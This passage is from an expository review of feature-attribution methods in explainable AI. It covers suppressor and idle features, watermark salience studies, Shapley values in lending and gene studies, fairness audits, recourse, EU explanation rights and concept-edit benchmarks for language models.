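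The lending model shows how these methods score an idle correlate. The table gives the scores for the suppressor X₂ and for postcode, coded as 1 for north and 0 for south. The Shapley values are for the case above and for the northern applicant who earns 80. Units differ between rows, so only the zeros are comparable.

| Method | Suppressor X₂ | Postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Model weight | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal Shapley value | 3 | 0 |
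| Conditional Shapley value | 1/2 | 0.06 |
| Pattern | 0 | 0.06 |
| FIRM | 0 | 0.12 |

Pattern and FIRM remove the suppressor, X₂, but give credit to the postcode, which the model ignores. Model weights and marginal values credit the suppressor but not the postcode. Excluding both features requires combining two tests. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* suggests keeping only features that a conventional method highlights and that also have a statistical association with the target. X₂ fails the association test, and the postcode fails the first test if the conventional method measures whether the model uses a feature.

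### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues turn the objection to suppressors into a formal requirement. An attribution method has the *statistical association property* if a non-zero score for a feature always indicates that the feature is statistically associated with the target:

$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y.$$

The property rules out nonzero scores for suppressors but not for idle correlates, and even a method that scores every feature zero satisfies it.

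Haufe and colleagues argue that the usual purposes of attribution all rely on this property. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and blood pressure normally rises with age. A good model uses age to adjust the blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees a high score for age, and knows that age is unrelated to the disease, may wrongly reject the model. A scientist may look for an effect of age that doesn't exist. A regulator who sees that a hiring model gives weight to sex may conclude that it favours one sex, when the model is removing the influence of sex from some other measurement.

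An interventionist would reply that age does change this model's output. If a nurse types 70 instead of 40 and leaves the blood pressure alone, the predicted risk changes. A list of what the output depends on would be false without age, and it would mislead a hospital that wanted to know which typing errors matter. *Causality in Explainable AI*, from CHAI, a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, gives a medical example of the same distinction. A model classified a brain scan correctly, but an explanation tool showed that it was using the patient's eyeball rather than the tumour. A developer would want to know that the eyeball affects the model's output, even though it doesn't cause the tumour.

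*Scrutinizing XAI* concedes that knowing a feature's influence on the output can be useful, for example in debugging. But it argues that studying the model without its data gives limited insight, because age and blood pressure are correlated and so nobody can manipulate them independently. That is true of the patient, but someone filling in the form that supplies the model's input can change either value alone.

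The harms in Haufe and colleagues' examples are real, but they come from misreading a score for use as a score for association. A score of zero for age would prevent that mistake but cause another, because the regulator would no longer learn that the hiring model uses sex. Reporting use and association separately would avoid both mistakes. Haufe and colleagues say that no single explanation can serve the regulator, the doctor and a developer who wants to remove unused features.

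### Tests that remove a feature

Researchers often check attributions with *faithfulness* tests. They remove or scramble the highest-scoring features and measure how much worse the model performs. If performance falls sharply, they treat the scores as correct.

In the suppressor example, shuffling the suppressor X₂ between cases raises the mean squared error from 0 to 20, and shuffling the informative feature X₁ raises it to 22. By this test, the suppressor is almost as important as the informative feature. Wilming and colleagues show that this happens with both shuffling and deletion, so an attribution method looks more faithful if it gives the suppressor a high score.

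For someone who wants to know what the model uses, that is the right result. The test also gives the right result for postcode, since shuffling it would change nothing. But removal has limits even as a test of use. Shuffling X₂ breaks its link to X₁ and creates impossible inputs, for which the model can return values as high as 11, although the target is never more than 1. The size of the fall in performance depends on these inputs. Shapley values also work by removing features, so their agreement with a removal test is not independent evidence that either is correct.

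Some tests retrain the model after removing each feature. This avoids impossible inputs but is a poor measure of how much the original model depended on the removed feature. If the lender deletes income and trains a new model to reproduce the old scores, the new model will use postcode and return 0.72 for north and 0.48 for south. Its accuracy depends on how well postcode predicts income.

### The suppressor benchmarks

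*Scrutinizing XAI* tests many methods on artificial 8-by-8-pixel images from two classes. The class affects a patch of pixels in the upper left and another in the lower left. A random distractor, unrelated to the class, affects the upper left and upper right. Correlated noise covers the whole image. A model can use the upper right to estimate the distractor and subtract it from the upper left, so the upper-right pixels are suppressors.

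The benchmark has 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths. The models are logistic regressions and single-layer neural networks, and at the highest signal strength they classify almost every image correctly. In the ground truth, a pixel is important if the class affects it. The main measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen important pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

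With no signal in the data, every method scored about 0.5, as it should. At the highest signal strength the results were:

| Methods | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Pattern, FIRM, PatternNet, PatternAttribution | Close to 1 |
| SHAP, Deep Taylor Decomposition, layer-wise relevance propagation | Moderate |
| LIME and two shuffling methods | About 0.6 |

LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the original model's outputs for similar inputs. The shuffling methods and layer-wise relevance propagation assigned more importance to the upper right, which contains only the distractor, than to the lower left, which contains only the signal.

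This is strong evidence that many popular methods fail to pick out features associated with the target. It does not show that they misdescribe the model, because the answer key counts a pixel in the upper right as a false positive even when the model relies on it. If the key had listed the pixels with non-zero weights, reading off the weights would have scored perfectly. The methods that scored best all rely on how features vary with the output or the target, which is close to what the key measures.

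The benchmark also reveals little about how attribution methods treat idle correlates. Its second measure, the precision of the highest scores, is designed to ignore most of the important pixels that a method misses, because a model may not use all of them. But no measure penalises a method for highlighting an informative pixel that the model does not use.

### Reducing false positives in non-linear models

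Pattern works only for linear models. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend it to others with a method called PatternLocal, which has two steps:

1. Fit a linear approximation to the model near the input in question, using LIME or a similar method. This gives a weight for each feature.
2. Take real data points near that input, calculate the approximation's output for each, and score each feature by its covariance with that output, divided by the output's variance.

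An example illustrating PatternLocal uses two hidden signals, s₁ and s₂, and a distractor d. The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the target is the sign of s₁s₂. The ideal model calculates (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which removes d. Near a point where s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the features' linear weights are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 1, so an ordinary local method gives the suppressor x₃ as much weight as x₁. PatternLocal gives x₃ zero attribution because its covariance with the linear output is proportional to 1 − 2 + 1 = 0.

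That derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. Using only nearby points weakens the correlations between features, and in a very small neighbourhood the scores become proportional to the original weights again. If the signals and the distractor are Gaussian with a variance of 1, and the neighbourhood is a Gaussian window of the same width, x₃ gets about 29 per cent of the score of x₁, which is better than 100 per cent but not zero. In Gjølbye and colleagues' own simulation, the average score for x₃ was almost zero.

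A larger test used XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of 40,000 images in which the experimenters hide Tetris-like shapes in noise. In one version, the class determines which shape appears. In another, the class depends on a combination of signs, and in a third, the shapes can move and rotate. Smoothing the noise makes neighbouring pixels correlated, which turns some background pixels into suppressors. One score measures how far the importance would have to move to match the true shape, and another measures the share of importance that falls outside it.

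PatternLocal beat every other method on the sign-combination task, and on the moving shapes when the noise was uncorrelated. With moving shapes and correlated noise, it still beat the other attribution methods by a wide margin, but two simple edge-detection filters, which don't use the model, did as well or better. The filters do well because the planted shapes have sharp edges, so a high score on this benchmark does not prove that a method provides any information about the model. Gjølbye and colleagues also show examples from brain scans with artificial lesions, which have softer outlines. In these examples, the filters fail and PatternLocal matches the lesions better than LIME.

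The researchers tuned every method's settings to match the known shapes in separate validation images. This makes the comparison fairer, but a user with real data has no known shapes to tune against. PatternLocal also needs representative training data in which the same pixel means roughly the same thing from one image to the next, as in medical scans taken from a standard angle.

Like Pattern, PatternLocal credits correlated features that the model doesn't use. If we applied it to the lending model, the local approximation in the first step would give postcode zero weight, but the second step would give it a positive score because northerners earn more. A correction that removes false positives when attributions are meant to show association can therefore introduce them when attributions are meant to show what the model uses.

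### Watermarks on horses, cats and dogs

The best-known success of attribution methods involves a feature that was in the dataset by accident. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a classifier that distinguished horses from cars. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output backwards through the network and divides it up at each layer. LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class than the other, and they concluded from this that the classifier relied on the watermark.

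Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested that conclusion by planting watermarks themselves. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and made three versions of the dataset:

- *Confounded*: a translucent watermark appears on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats.
- *Balanced*: it appears on half of each.
- *No watermark*: the photographs are unaltered.

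They trained convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier, on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points for each split. Then they tested every network on all three versions. AUROC here is 100 times the probability that the network rates a random dog image as more likely to be a dog than a random cat image.

| Training data | Confounded test | Balanced test | No-watermark test |
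|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The confounded networks rely on the watermark. They do best when it indicates a dog and score 13 points lower when it no longer does.

Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to each test photograph, once with the watermark and once without it. For each result, they divided the average absolute score in the watermark's area by the average for the whole image. This ratio was about 2 for photographs with the watermark and about 1 for those without it, whatever data the network was trained on. If the methods reflected what the networks had learned, the ratio should have been much higher for the confounded networks.

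The table shows the percentage of the variation in this ratio that each factor explains (R² × 100). The first column combines all three types of network.

| Method | Watermark present or absent in the photograph | Confounded or balanced training | All three types of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45 | 2 | 31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 64 | 2 | 11 |
| Gradient SHAP | 63 | 2 | 10 |
| LRP-ε | 67 | 3 | 8 |
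| LRP-αβ | 54 | 3 | 15 |

The last column is larger because the networks that had never seen a watermark had the highest ratios of all. An edge-detection filter and the raw brightness of the image gave patterns similar to those from the attribution methods, with the watermark's presence explaining 39 and 51 per cent of the variation. Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflect *salience*, meaning how much a structure stands out in the image, and depend little on what the model learned.

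### Was the watermark idle?

The results for the networks trained without watermarks support that conclusion less well than they may appear to. These networks learned nothing about watermarks, but watermarks still change their output. The three test sets contain the same photographs, so the AUROC would be identical on all three if watermarks had no effect. It falls from 89.8 to 87.1 when watermarks appear on half of each class, and to 84.7 when they appear mostly on dogs. The larger fall on this confounded set suggests that watermarks tend to shift these networks' outputs towards cat, although the size of the fall varied considerably between networks. A method that highlights the watermark may therefore be correct about what affects the output.

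The watermark is closer to causally idle in the balanced networks, since their AUROC stays between 88.6 and 89.2. The attribution methods still gave it about twice the average importance. But a stable AUROC doesn't prove that the watermark is idle, because AUROC measures only how the network ranks dogs and cats overall and might not reflect small changes to individual outputs.

The balanced networks may also use some of the watermark's pixels to cancel out its effect on others. The suppressor example shows how this could produce a high score. The marginal Shapley values there are −2 and 3, so their absolute values add up to 5. If X₂ rises to 5 in the world, the output stays at 1, but that sum rises to 9. Clark and colleagues' ratio also uses absolute values, so a watermark could have a high ratio even if its pixels as a group have no effect on the output.

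The comparison between confounded and balanced networks is harder to dismiss. Watermarks greatly affect the performance of the confounded networks and hardly affect that of the balanced ones, yet the attributions are nearly the same. The 2 or 3 per cent of variation explained by the type of training slightly understates the difference, because the watermark's presence already accounts for 61 to 70 per cent of the variation among these two groups. But even of the remaining variation, the type of training explains only about a tenth at most. All five methods gave slightly higher ratios for the confounded networks, and the difference was statistically significant but far too small to notice in a single heat map.

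Pixel brightness explains part of this. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colours encoded in reverse, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The images looked the same and the networks performed equally well, but the watermark now lowered the ratio for Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε instead of raising it. Integrated Gradients showed the same reversal for the confounded and balanced networks.

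A linear model with two pixels shows how this can happen. Suppose both pixels have a weight of 0.1, and one is bright (0.9) and the other dark (0.2). With a reference value of zero, their scores are 0.09 and 0.02. Reversing the pixel values changes them to 0.1 and 0.8, and an equivalent model has weights of −0.1 and a different constant. The scores are now −0.01 and −0.08, so the dark pixel seems more important, although each image still gets the same output as before. The first pair of scores compares the image with a black one, and the second compares it with a white one. But we want to compare it with the same photograph without the watermark.

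A second experiment changed the lightness of whole images, using 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. Some networks had learned to associate darkness with animals and brightness with vehicles, and their AUROC fell from 96.8 to 64.3 when that association disappeared. Four of the five methods gave more importance to lightness in brighter images and less in darker ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. The fifth, Deconvolution, gave lightness extra importance in darkened and brightened images only for networks that had learned to use it, as a method that reflects the model should.

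Clark and colleagues tested only one general type of network and used default settings for the attribution methods, so other combinations might work better. However, they used the same LRP settings as Lapuschkin and colleagues and found the same bright watermark in the heat maps. The horse classifier may well have relied on its watermark, as the confounded networks did, but the heat map alone could not have established this, because a similar one also appeared for networks that did not rely on the watermark. A more direct test would be to paste the watermark onto photographs of cars and check whether the output moves towards "horse".

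## Applied studies in lending, discrimination, science and user understanding

Clark and colleagues could tell that their heat maps were misleading because they had trained the networks themselves. People who use attributions in practice can rarely check them this way, and they want different things from the scores. A rejected applicant wants to know why the model turned her down. A biologist may not care about the model and only want a list of genes to test.

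Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that how a method treats correlated features should depend on what the scores are for. Scores are *true to the model* if they describe what one trained model does with its inputs, and *true to the data* if they reflect the correlations between features. Chen and colleagues recommend marginal Shapley values for explaining a model and conditional ones for learning about the process that produced the data. The paper partly replies to Kumar and colleagues, who had treated the conflict between marginal and conditional values as a reason to distrust Shapley values altogether.

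### How correlation moves credit

For a linear model, the marginal Shapley value of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the feature's average. Chen and colleagues use the model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, with Gaussian features that have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. At the input (1, 1, 1), the marginal values are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of ρ and x₁ is independent of both, the conditional values work out as

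$$\phi_1 = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = 2 + \frac{\rho}{2}, \qquad \phi_3 = 3 - \frac{\rho}{2}.$$

Suppose we reveal x₂ before x₃. Learning that x₂ is 1 raises the expected value of x₃ from 0 to ρ, so x₂ contributes 2 + 3ρ. If we reveal x₂ after x₃, it contributes 2 − 2ρ. The score for x₂ is the average of the two, 2 + ρ/2. As the correlation rises towards 1, the scores for x₂ and x₃ both approach 2.5.

If x₂ had a coefficient of 0 instead of 2, it would be idle, but the same calculation would still attribute 3ρ/2 to it. With a correlation of 0.8, that is 1.2 of the 3 points that x₃ adds to the output.

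Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in health survey data on 25,535 people. Their linear model of mortality did not use body mass index, but when they added it to the list of features to score, it received conditional credit that had previously gone to the other features.

### Loans and leukaemia genes

To show when marginal values are the better choice, Chen and colleagues used records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values. Following each ranking, they replaced as many as ten features with their averages, one after another, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much further with the marginal ranking.

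This result was almost inevitable. The log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, so setting feature i to its average lowers them by exactly βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is the marginal Shapley value. No order therefore lowers the predicted risk faster than starting with the feature that has the largest marginal value and working down. The experiment is a good illustration of what marginal values mean, but it isn't independent evidence that they help applicants.

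The biological experiment is more informative because the correct answer was set independently of the model. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then trained a lasso and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes at each position in the list.

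It did so because the lasso tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Suppose genes A and B are near-copies and only A affects the response. If the lasso happens to pick B, A is idle in the model, gets a marginal score of zero and falls to the bottom of the list. Conditional values give the two genes similar scores, so A stays near the top. But they also give similar scores if the lasso correctly picks A, and then the laboratory may waste an experiment on B. Conditional values don't identify which gene matters, but they make the biologist less likely to overlook it, which is probably worthwhile when missing a gene is worse than running a failed test.

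Chen and colleagues also got this benefit more easily by training an elastic net, a relative of the lasso that spreads weight over correlated features. Marginal values for the elastic net recovered more of the true genes than marginal values for the lasso, and worked about as well as conditional values for the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating what the conditional values required took six hours on a laptop. A scientist can avoid the need for a method that credits idle features by choosing a model in which correlated genes aren't idle, but a loan applicant can't, because the lender's model is already fixed.

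Later work, including that of Haufe and colleagues, supports the idea that the purpose matters, but not this pairing of each purpose with one rule. Conditional values give credit to suppressors, so they fail Haufe and colleagues' test of association with the target. They also don't reliably identify causes. In the simulation, the genes affected the drug response and never the reverse. In real patients, the disease may alter a gene's activity, and that gene would then predict the disease well without causing it. Taufiq and colleagues showed that marginal values can also mislead, because a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs can hide its reliance on race.

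### Redlining and indirect influence

Discrimination is hard to assign to either side of the distinction, because it can depend on both the model and the data. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) starts with redlining, where the decision process left out race but used postcode, which is closely linked to race in a segregated city. Race was the idle correlate and postcode was the feature in use, whereas in the lending model postcode is idle and income is in use. Changing the race recorded on an application would not have affected the decision, so an auditor who tested only that would have missed the discrimination.

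Scrambling race and postcode together would reveal their joint influence, but Adler and colleagues object that it also destroys any other information the postcode carries about the loan, and that other features may still carry information about race. They propose to change the data as little as possible until nobody can predict race from the remaining features. The auditor then runs the original model on the altered data, without retraining it, and measures how much its performance changes.

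We can follow the steps for postcode in the lending example, where 80 per cent of northerners and 20 per cent of southerners earn 80, and everybody else earns 40:

1. Line up the northerners from lowest to highest income, and do the same for the southerners.
2. Match the people at the same relative position in the two lines, and give both the midpoint of their incomes.
3. Run the model on the new incomes.

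The bottom fifth of each line keeps an income of 40 and the top fifth keeps 80. In between, northerners earn 80 and southerners earn 40, so the audit assigns them all 60. Income now has the same distribution in both areas and can't be used to predict the postcode. If the lender approves scores above 0.70, it approves 80 per cent of northerners and 20 per cent of southerners with the original incomes, but 20 per cent of each with the altered ones. Since the two groups are the same size, the audit has changed 30 per cent of all decisions, even though the model doesn't use the postcode.

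Adler and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which feature A was the row number, B was twice A, and C was minus A. The data also contained a random number and a constant. The decision tree they trained used only A. The table gives the share of the tree's predictions that stayed the same after each audit, so a lower number means the feature had more influence. The direct audit is an earlier method by Henelius and colleagues that scrambles features.

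| Feature | Used by the tree? | Direct audit | Indirect audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | No | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| C | No | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Random number | No | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Constant | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both audits are correct, but they measure different things. But the random number's 0.96 is a reason for caution about small effects. Adler and colleagues point out that the random number identifies each row, so an overfitted model could use it to predict accurately, though this tree used only A. The method also alters one feature at a time, so it may not remove information contained only in a combination of features.

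In census data, years of education and level of education record the same fact. For a decision tree that predicts income, both scored 0.65 on the indirect audit, where lower scores mean more influence, but they scored 0.92 and 0.98 on the direct audit. Race scored 0.92 on the indirect audit, so it had little influence on this tree, even through other features.

### What a score for postcode proves

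Conditional Shapley values can also detect indirect influence, and they give the northern applicant's postcode a score of 0.06. But it is unclear whether this shows that income is a discriminatory proxy or only that northerners earn more.

A second hypothetical lender ignores income and asks whether the applicant has a loyalty card from a northern supermarket. Eighty per cent of northerners have the card and 20 per cent of southerners do. The model returns 0.80 for people with the card and 0.40 for everyone else. Neither the card nor the postcode is related to repayment. This looks like plain discrimination by proxy, whereas income is at least a plausible reason to expect repayment. Yet a northerner with a card gets a conditional score of 0.06 for postcode, the same as before. The formula contains the model and the distribution of the features but not the target, so the score doesn't depend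 on whether the proxy predicts repayment.

Adler and colleagues' audit has a similar difficulty. Counting changed decisions gives 30 per cent for the card model too. Measuring the loss of accuracy, which is how they define indirect influence, gives zero, because the card model's decisions were already no better than guesses. The accuracy measure would therefore show no influence in the case where the lender has the least justification.

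A separate audit of outcomes would work better. An auditor can start by comparing the two groups' average scores, 0.72 and 0.48, which requires no attribution method, and then check how often people with each score repay. With the card model, people who scored 0.40 repay as often as people who scored 0.80, so their lower scores are unjustified. With the income model, people with higher scores should repay more often. The auditor should also compare northerners and southerners who have the same score, since southerners who repay more often than their scores suggest have good reason to complain. The main obstacle is that lenders can observe repayment only among the applicants they approved.

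Averaging marginal values by group shows which features account for a gap between groups. Each applicant's scores add up to the difference between the model's output for her and the overall average, so the gap between two groups is the sum of the gaps in their average scores. In the income model, income averages +0.12 for northerners and −0.12 for southerners, while postcode averages zero for both, so the whole gap of 0.24 is due to income. If a redlining lender's model used postcodes, the gap between racial groups would appear under postcode. Detecting this would require a record of applicants' race, but race would not need a score of its own.

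### Advice for a rejected applicant

The LendingClub experiment changed entries in a file, while a real applicant has to change something in her life. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show how far the two can differ. *Recourse* means the actions that would reverse an unfavourable decision. In their example, a bank grants a loan if

salary + 5 × bank balance ≥ $225,000.

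In one example, a lender approves applicants whose salary plus five times their balance is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. If only one of the two changes, he needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But people in this example save 30 per cent of their salary, so a raise also increases the balance. A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough, rather than $25,000, because it brings his salary to $85,000 and his balance to $28,000, for a total of exactly $225,000.

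To calculate the new balance, Karimi and colleagues first work out how much of the applicant's current balance doesn't come from his salary. Thirty per cent of his salary is $22,500, so the remaining $2,500 comes from other sources. They assume that this amount stays the same, change the salary and recalculate the balance. Their method then searches for the set of actions that takes the least effort and leads to approval after all its consequences are counted.

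They prove that acting on an edited file is guaranteed to produce the edited values only if the features one changes don't affect other features. Otherwise the applicant can end up with different values. That can be harmless, as with the unnecessary $25,000 raise, but the advice can also fail. In another of their examples, a farming team moves a rice paddy uphill because the model predicts a better yield at that altitude. Higher ground is also colder, so the predicted yield may not improve.

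Idle features make the problem worse. Suppose the bank's model looked only at the balance and required $30,000. Salary would be idle and have a marginal score of zero, but a raise of about $16,700 would add $5,000 to the applicant's savings and get him the loan. An adviser who relied on marginal values would never suggest seeking a raise. Conditional values would be nonzero for salary, but also for a postcode that shares a cause with income, and someone who moved north on that advice would gain nothing. Neither rule distinguishes an idle feature that influences a used one from one that is only correlated with it.

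Sound advice therefore needs a causal model of the applicant's circumstances. Karimi and colleagues assume that the adviser knows all the relevant equations and that there are no hidden common causes, conditions that a bank would find hard to meet.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

The European Union's AI Act gives some people a legal right to an explanation. *Article 86*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, says the right covers decisions that a *deployer*, such as a bank, bases on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III. The list includes credit scoring, but the right doesn't cover the systems listed under critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer then owes her "clear and meaningful explanations" of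 the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

The article does not mention feature attributions or specify whether a feature the system ignored can be a main element. The main elements are most naturally read as the things that determined the result, which would include income but not postcode. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Knowing that the postcode had no effect would save an applicant from challenging the wrong thing. But to challenge the gap between north and south, she needs figures for both groups, which an account of her own decision won't contain.

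The right in Article 86 has probably applied since 2 August 2026. That is the Act's general application date, and it also appears in the current text reproduced in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. In July 2026 the EU postponed several obligations through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026). However, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, says that the dates stay the same for obligations the amendments do not specifically address, and the AI Act Service Desk marks no change to Article 86.

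However, the amended *Article 113* delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, and Section 1 contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system until then, so it has nothing to explain under Article 86.

An applicant may not need Article 86, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, this condition refers to the explanation rights in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law.

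### Showing people what makes no difference

Most explanations leave people to guess which features the model ignored. *Alterfactual Explanations* (Mertes, Karle and colleagues, 2022) proposes showing these features directly. An *alterfactual* changes the input as much as possible while leaving both the decision and the distance to the decision boundary unchanged, whereas a counterfactual makes the smallest change that would alter the decision. For the northern applicant, the alterfactual would be a southerner with the same income and score.

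They tested the idea on 113 people recruited online, using an imaginary AI that detects forged historical documents. It received three features and followed these rules, which the participants did not know:

- A document with 50 words or fewer is forged.
- A document with 51 to 150 words is forged if the parchment is light or medium, but not if it is dark.
- Every other document is authentic, and the year of creation never matters.

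Participants saw alterfactuals, counterfactuals, both or neither. They predicted the AI's decision on eight documents and then rated how relevant each feature was. The alterfactual group rated relevance more accurately than every other group, by 0.89 standard deviations compared with the counterfactual group and 0.82 compared with people who saw no explanation. People who saw both types of explanation did worse than those who saw only alterfactuals, perhaps because there was too much to take in. The groups did not differ significantly in their predictions.

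The detailed results give weaker support for telling people about idle features. The advantage came almost entirely from parchment colour, which matters for some documents and not for others. The groups did not differ significantly on the year of creation, the only feature that was idle everywhere. The comparison was also no longer fully random, because the researchers moved anyone who had not opened any explanation into the no-explanation group. The reported statistics imply that only 45 of the 113 people remained in the three explanation groups.

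In *Relevant Irrelevance*, a follow-up that used a real network, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier to tell ankle boots from sneakers, and a second network to generate alterfactual and counterfactual pictures. The alterfactual pictures changed features such as the shoe's colour or the width of the boot shaft, and the classifier's decision stayed the same for 96 per cent of them. The study had 131 participants aged 18 to 29, again in four groups.

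| | 2022, imaginary forgery detector | 2024, real shoe classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Rating which features matter | Better with alterfactuals alone | No significant difference |
| Predicting the AI's decisions | No significant difference | Better with alterfactuals, alone or combined with counterfactuals |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | No significant difference | No significant difference |

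The researchers suggest that people already knew what distinguishes a boot from a sneaker, and even the group without explanations was good at identifying the relevant features. The answer key is also uncertain, because nobody could read the classifier's rules. The researchers chose the "irrelevant" features from their own experience with the classifier and from LIME and SHAP scores, so someone who disagreed with the key may have been right about the classifier. The prediction task doesn't have this problem, so its result is stronger.

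Both papers use lending to motivate the method. They claim that if an applicant learns the decision would be the same whatever her skin colour, this establishes that the system is fair in that respect. Redlining is a counterexample, since the race entry can be idle while the model discriminates by postcode. An alterfactual that changes only the skin colour would be accurate but could falsely reassure her.

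Neither study tested correlated features, which would be harder to show in pictures. The picture generator learns to produce realistic images, and if two features nearly always occur together, a realistic picture can't change one of them much without changing the other. A form with a few entries can easily show a southerner who earns 80. A useful experiment would show people that example, tell them that northerners score higher on average, and ask what would happen to an applicant's score if a clerk changed the postcode on her form, and what would happen if she moved.

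## Interventions on text and activations in language models

A lender's application form has separate boxes for postcode and income, so a clerk can enter any combination of the two. If the lender replaces the form with a letter read by a language model, the input no longer has separate boxes, and somebody has to decide what to change.

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them in a series of layers. A "feature" of the letter could therefore be:

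- a token, such as the word "north" in the applicant's address
- a concept that the text expresses, such as living in the north, which the address, the name of a school and a remark about the weather might all convey
- a direction in the activations, meaning a weighted sum of those numbers that is usually high when a letter comes from the north

A word can be causally idle even when the information it conveys is not. Deleting "north" from a letter might leave the model's output unchanged because the letter also names a northern town, even though the model would respond differently to a letter from a southerner.

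### Deleting words and editing concepts

Deleting a token is the simplest intervention on a text, but it rarely changes only one thing. Deleting "rude" from the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" removes the criticism of the service, but it also leaves the ungrammatical ending "but waiter". If a model then predicts a different star rating, either change may be the cause. Deletion can also miss a feature that matters. If the waiter was "rude and unhelpful", removing either adjective leaves a complaint about the service, so the predicted rating may not change, which is another case of overdetermination.

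A person can avoid both problems by rewriting the sentence. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for concept-based explanations, started with 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Paid workers edited one aspect of each review (the food, service, ambiance or noise) and had to keep everything else the same. They might be asked to change the opinion of the food from negative to positive, as *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) describes, or to remove any opinion about the service. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals.

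Five people then labelled each aspect of each text, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. For 99 per cent of the edits, a majority agreed that the edited aspect had the intended value. In the lobster example, making the food terrible lowers the rating from 4 to 2, and making the waiter friendly raises it to 5.

The effect of a concept on a model is the model's output for the edited review minus its output for the original. Abraham and colleagues trained BERT, a 2018 language model, to predict the star ratings. The table shows the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive.

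| Aspect | Change in people's ratings | Change in BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The middle column describes the target and the last column describes the output. Abraham and colleagues consider the two well aligned, and both columns rank the aspects in the same order. But BERT responds to service about 45 per cent more strongly than people do, so an explanation that was correct about diners would be wrong about BERT.

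They then tested whether existing explanation methods could predict these effects without seeing the edited reviews. Most methods, including ConceptSHAP, which calculates Shapley values for concepts, did worse than a simple baseline that finds another real review with the desired combination of aspects and compares the model's two outputs. The comparison was not quite even, because the baseline was given the change whose effect it had to predict and used estimated labels for all four aspects, while ConceptSHAP had neither.

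CEBaB provides less evidence about correlated but idle features, because all four of its aspects affect both the ratings and BERT's predictions. A method could therefore do well on the benchmark and still attribute importance to a concept that correlates with good reviews but has no effect on the model.

### Edits with consequences

CEBaB's editors changed one aspect of a text and held the others fixed. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a successor, lets a change to one concept affect others. Its three artificial datasets contain interviews with nurses about their risk of violence at work, medical forum posts, and personal statements from job applicants.

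Each dataset has a causal graph with at least eight concepts and an equation for each concept. In the graph for job applicants, gender affects an applicant's quality label only through other concepts, such as education and work experience. To produce a matching pair of statements, the researchers:

1. draw values for all the concepts, along with an invented author and a template for the text
2. have GPT-4o write a statement from them
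3. change the applicant's gender, keep all the random influences the same, and recalculate the concepts that depend on gender
4. have GPT-4o write the statement again with the same author and template

They turn off randomness in GPT-4o's writing so that chance cannot add differences between the two statements.

The result is a total effect, in Woodward's sense, while CEBaB's edits are meant to measure a direct effect. A model that ignored every mention of gender could still give the second statement a different score because it describes a different education. Gender would then be idle as a concept in the text, but it would still affect the score by changing what the text says, just as a postcode can affect a score through income.

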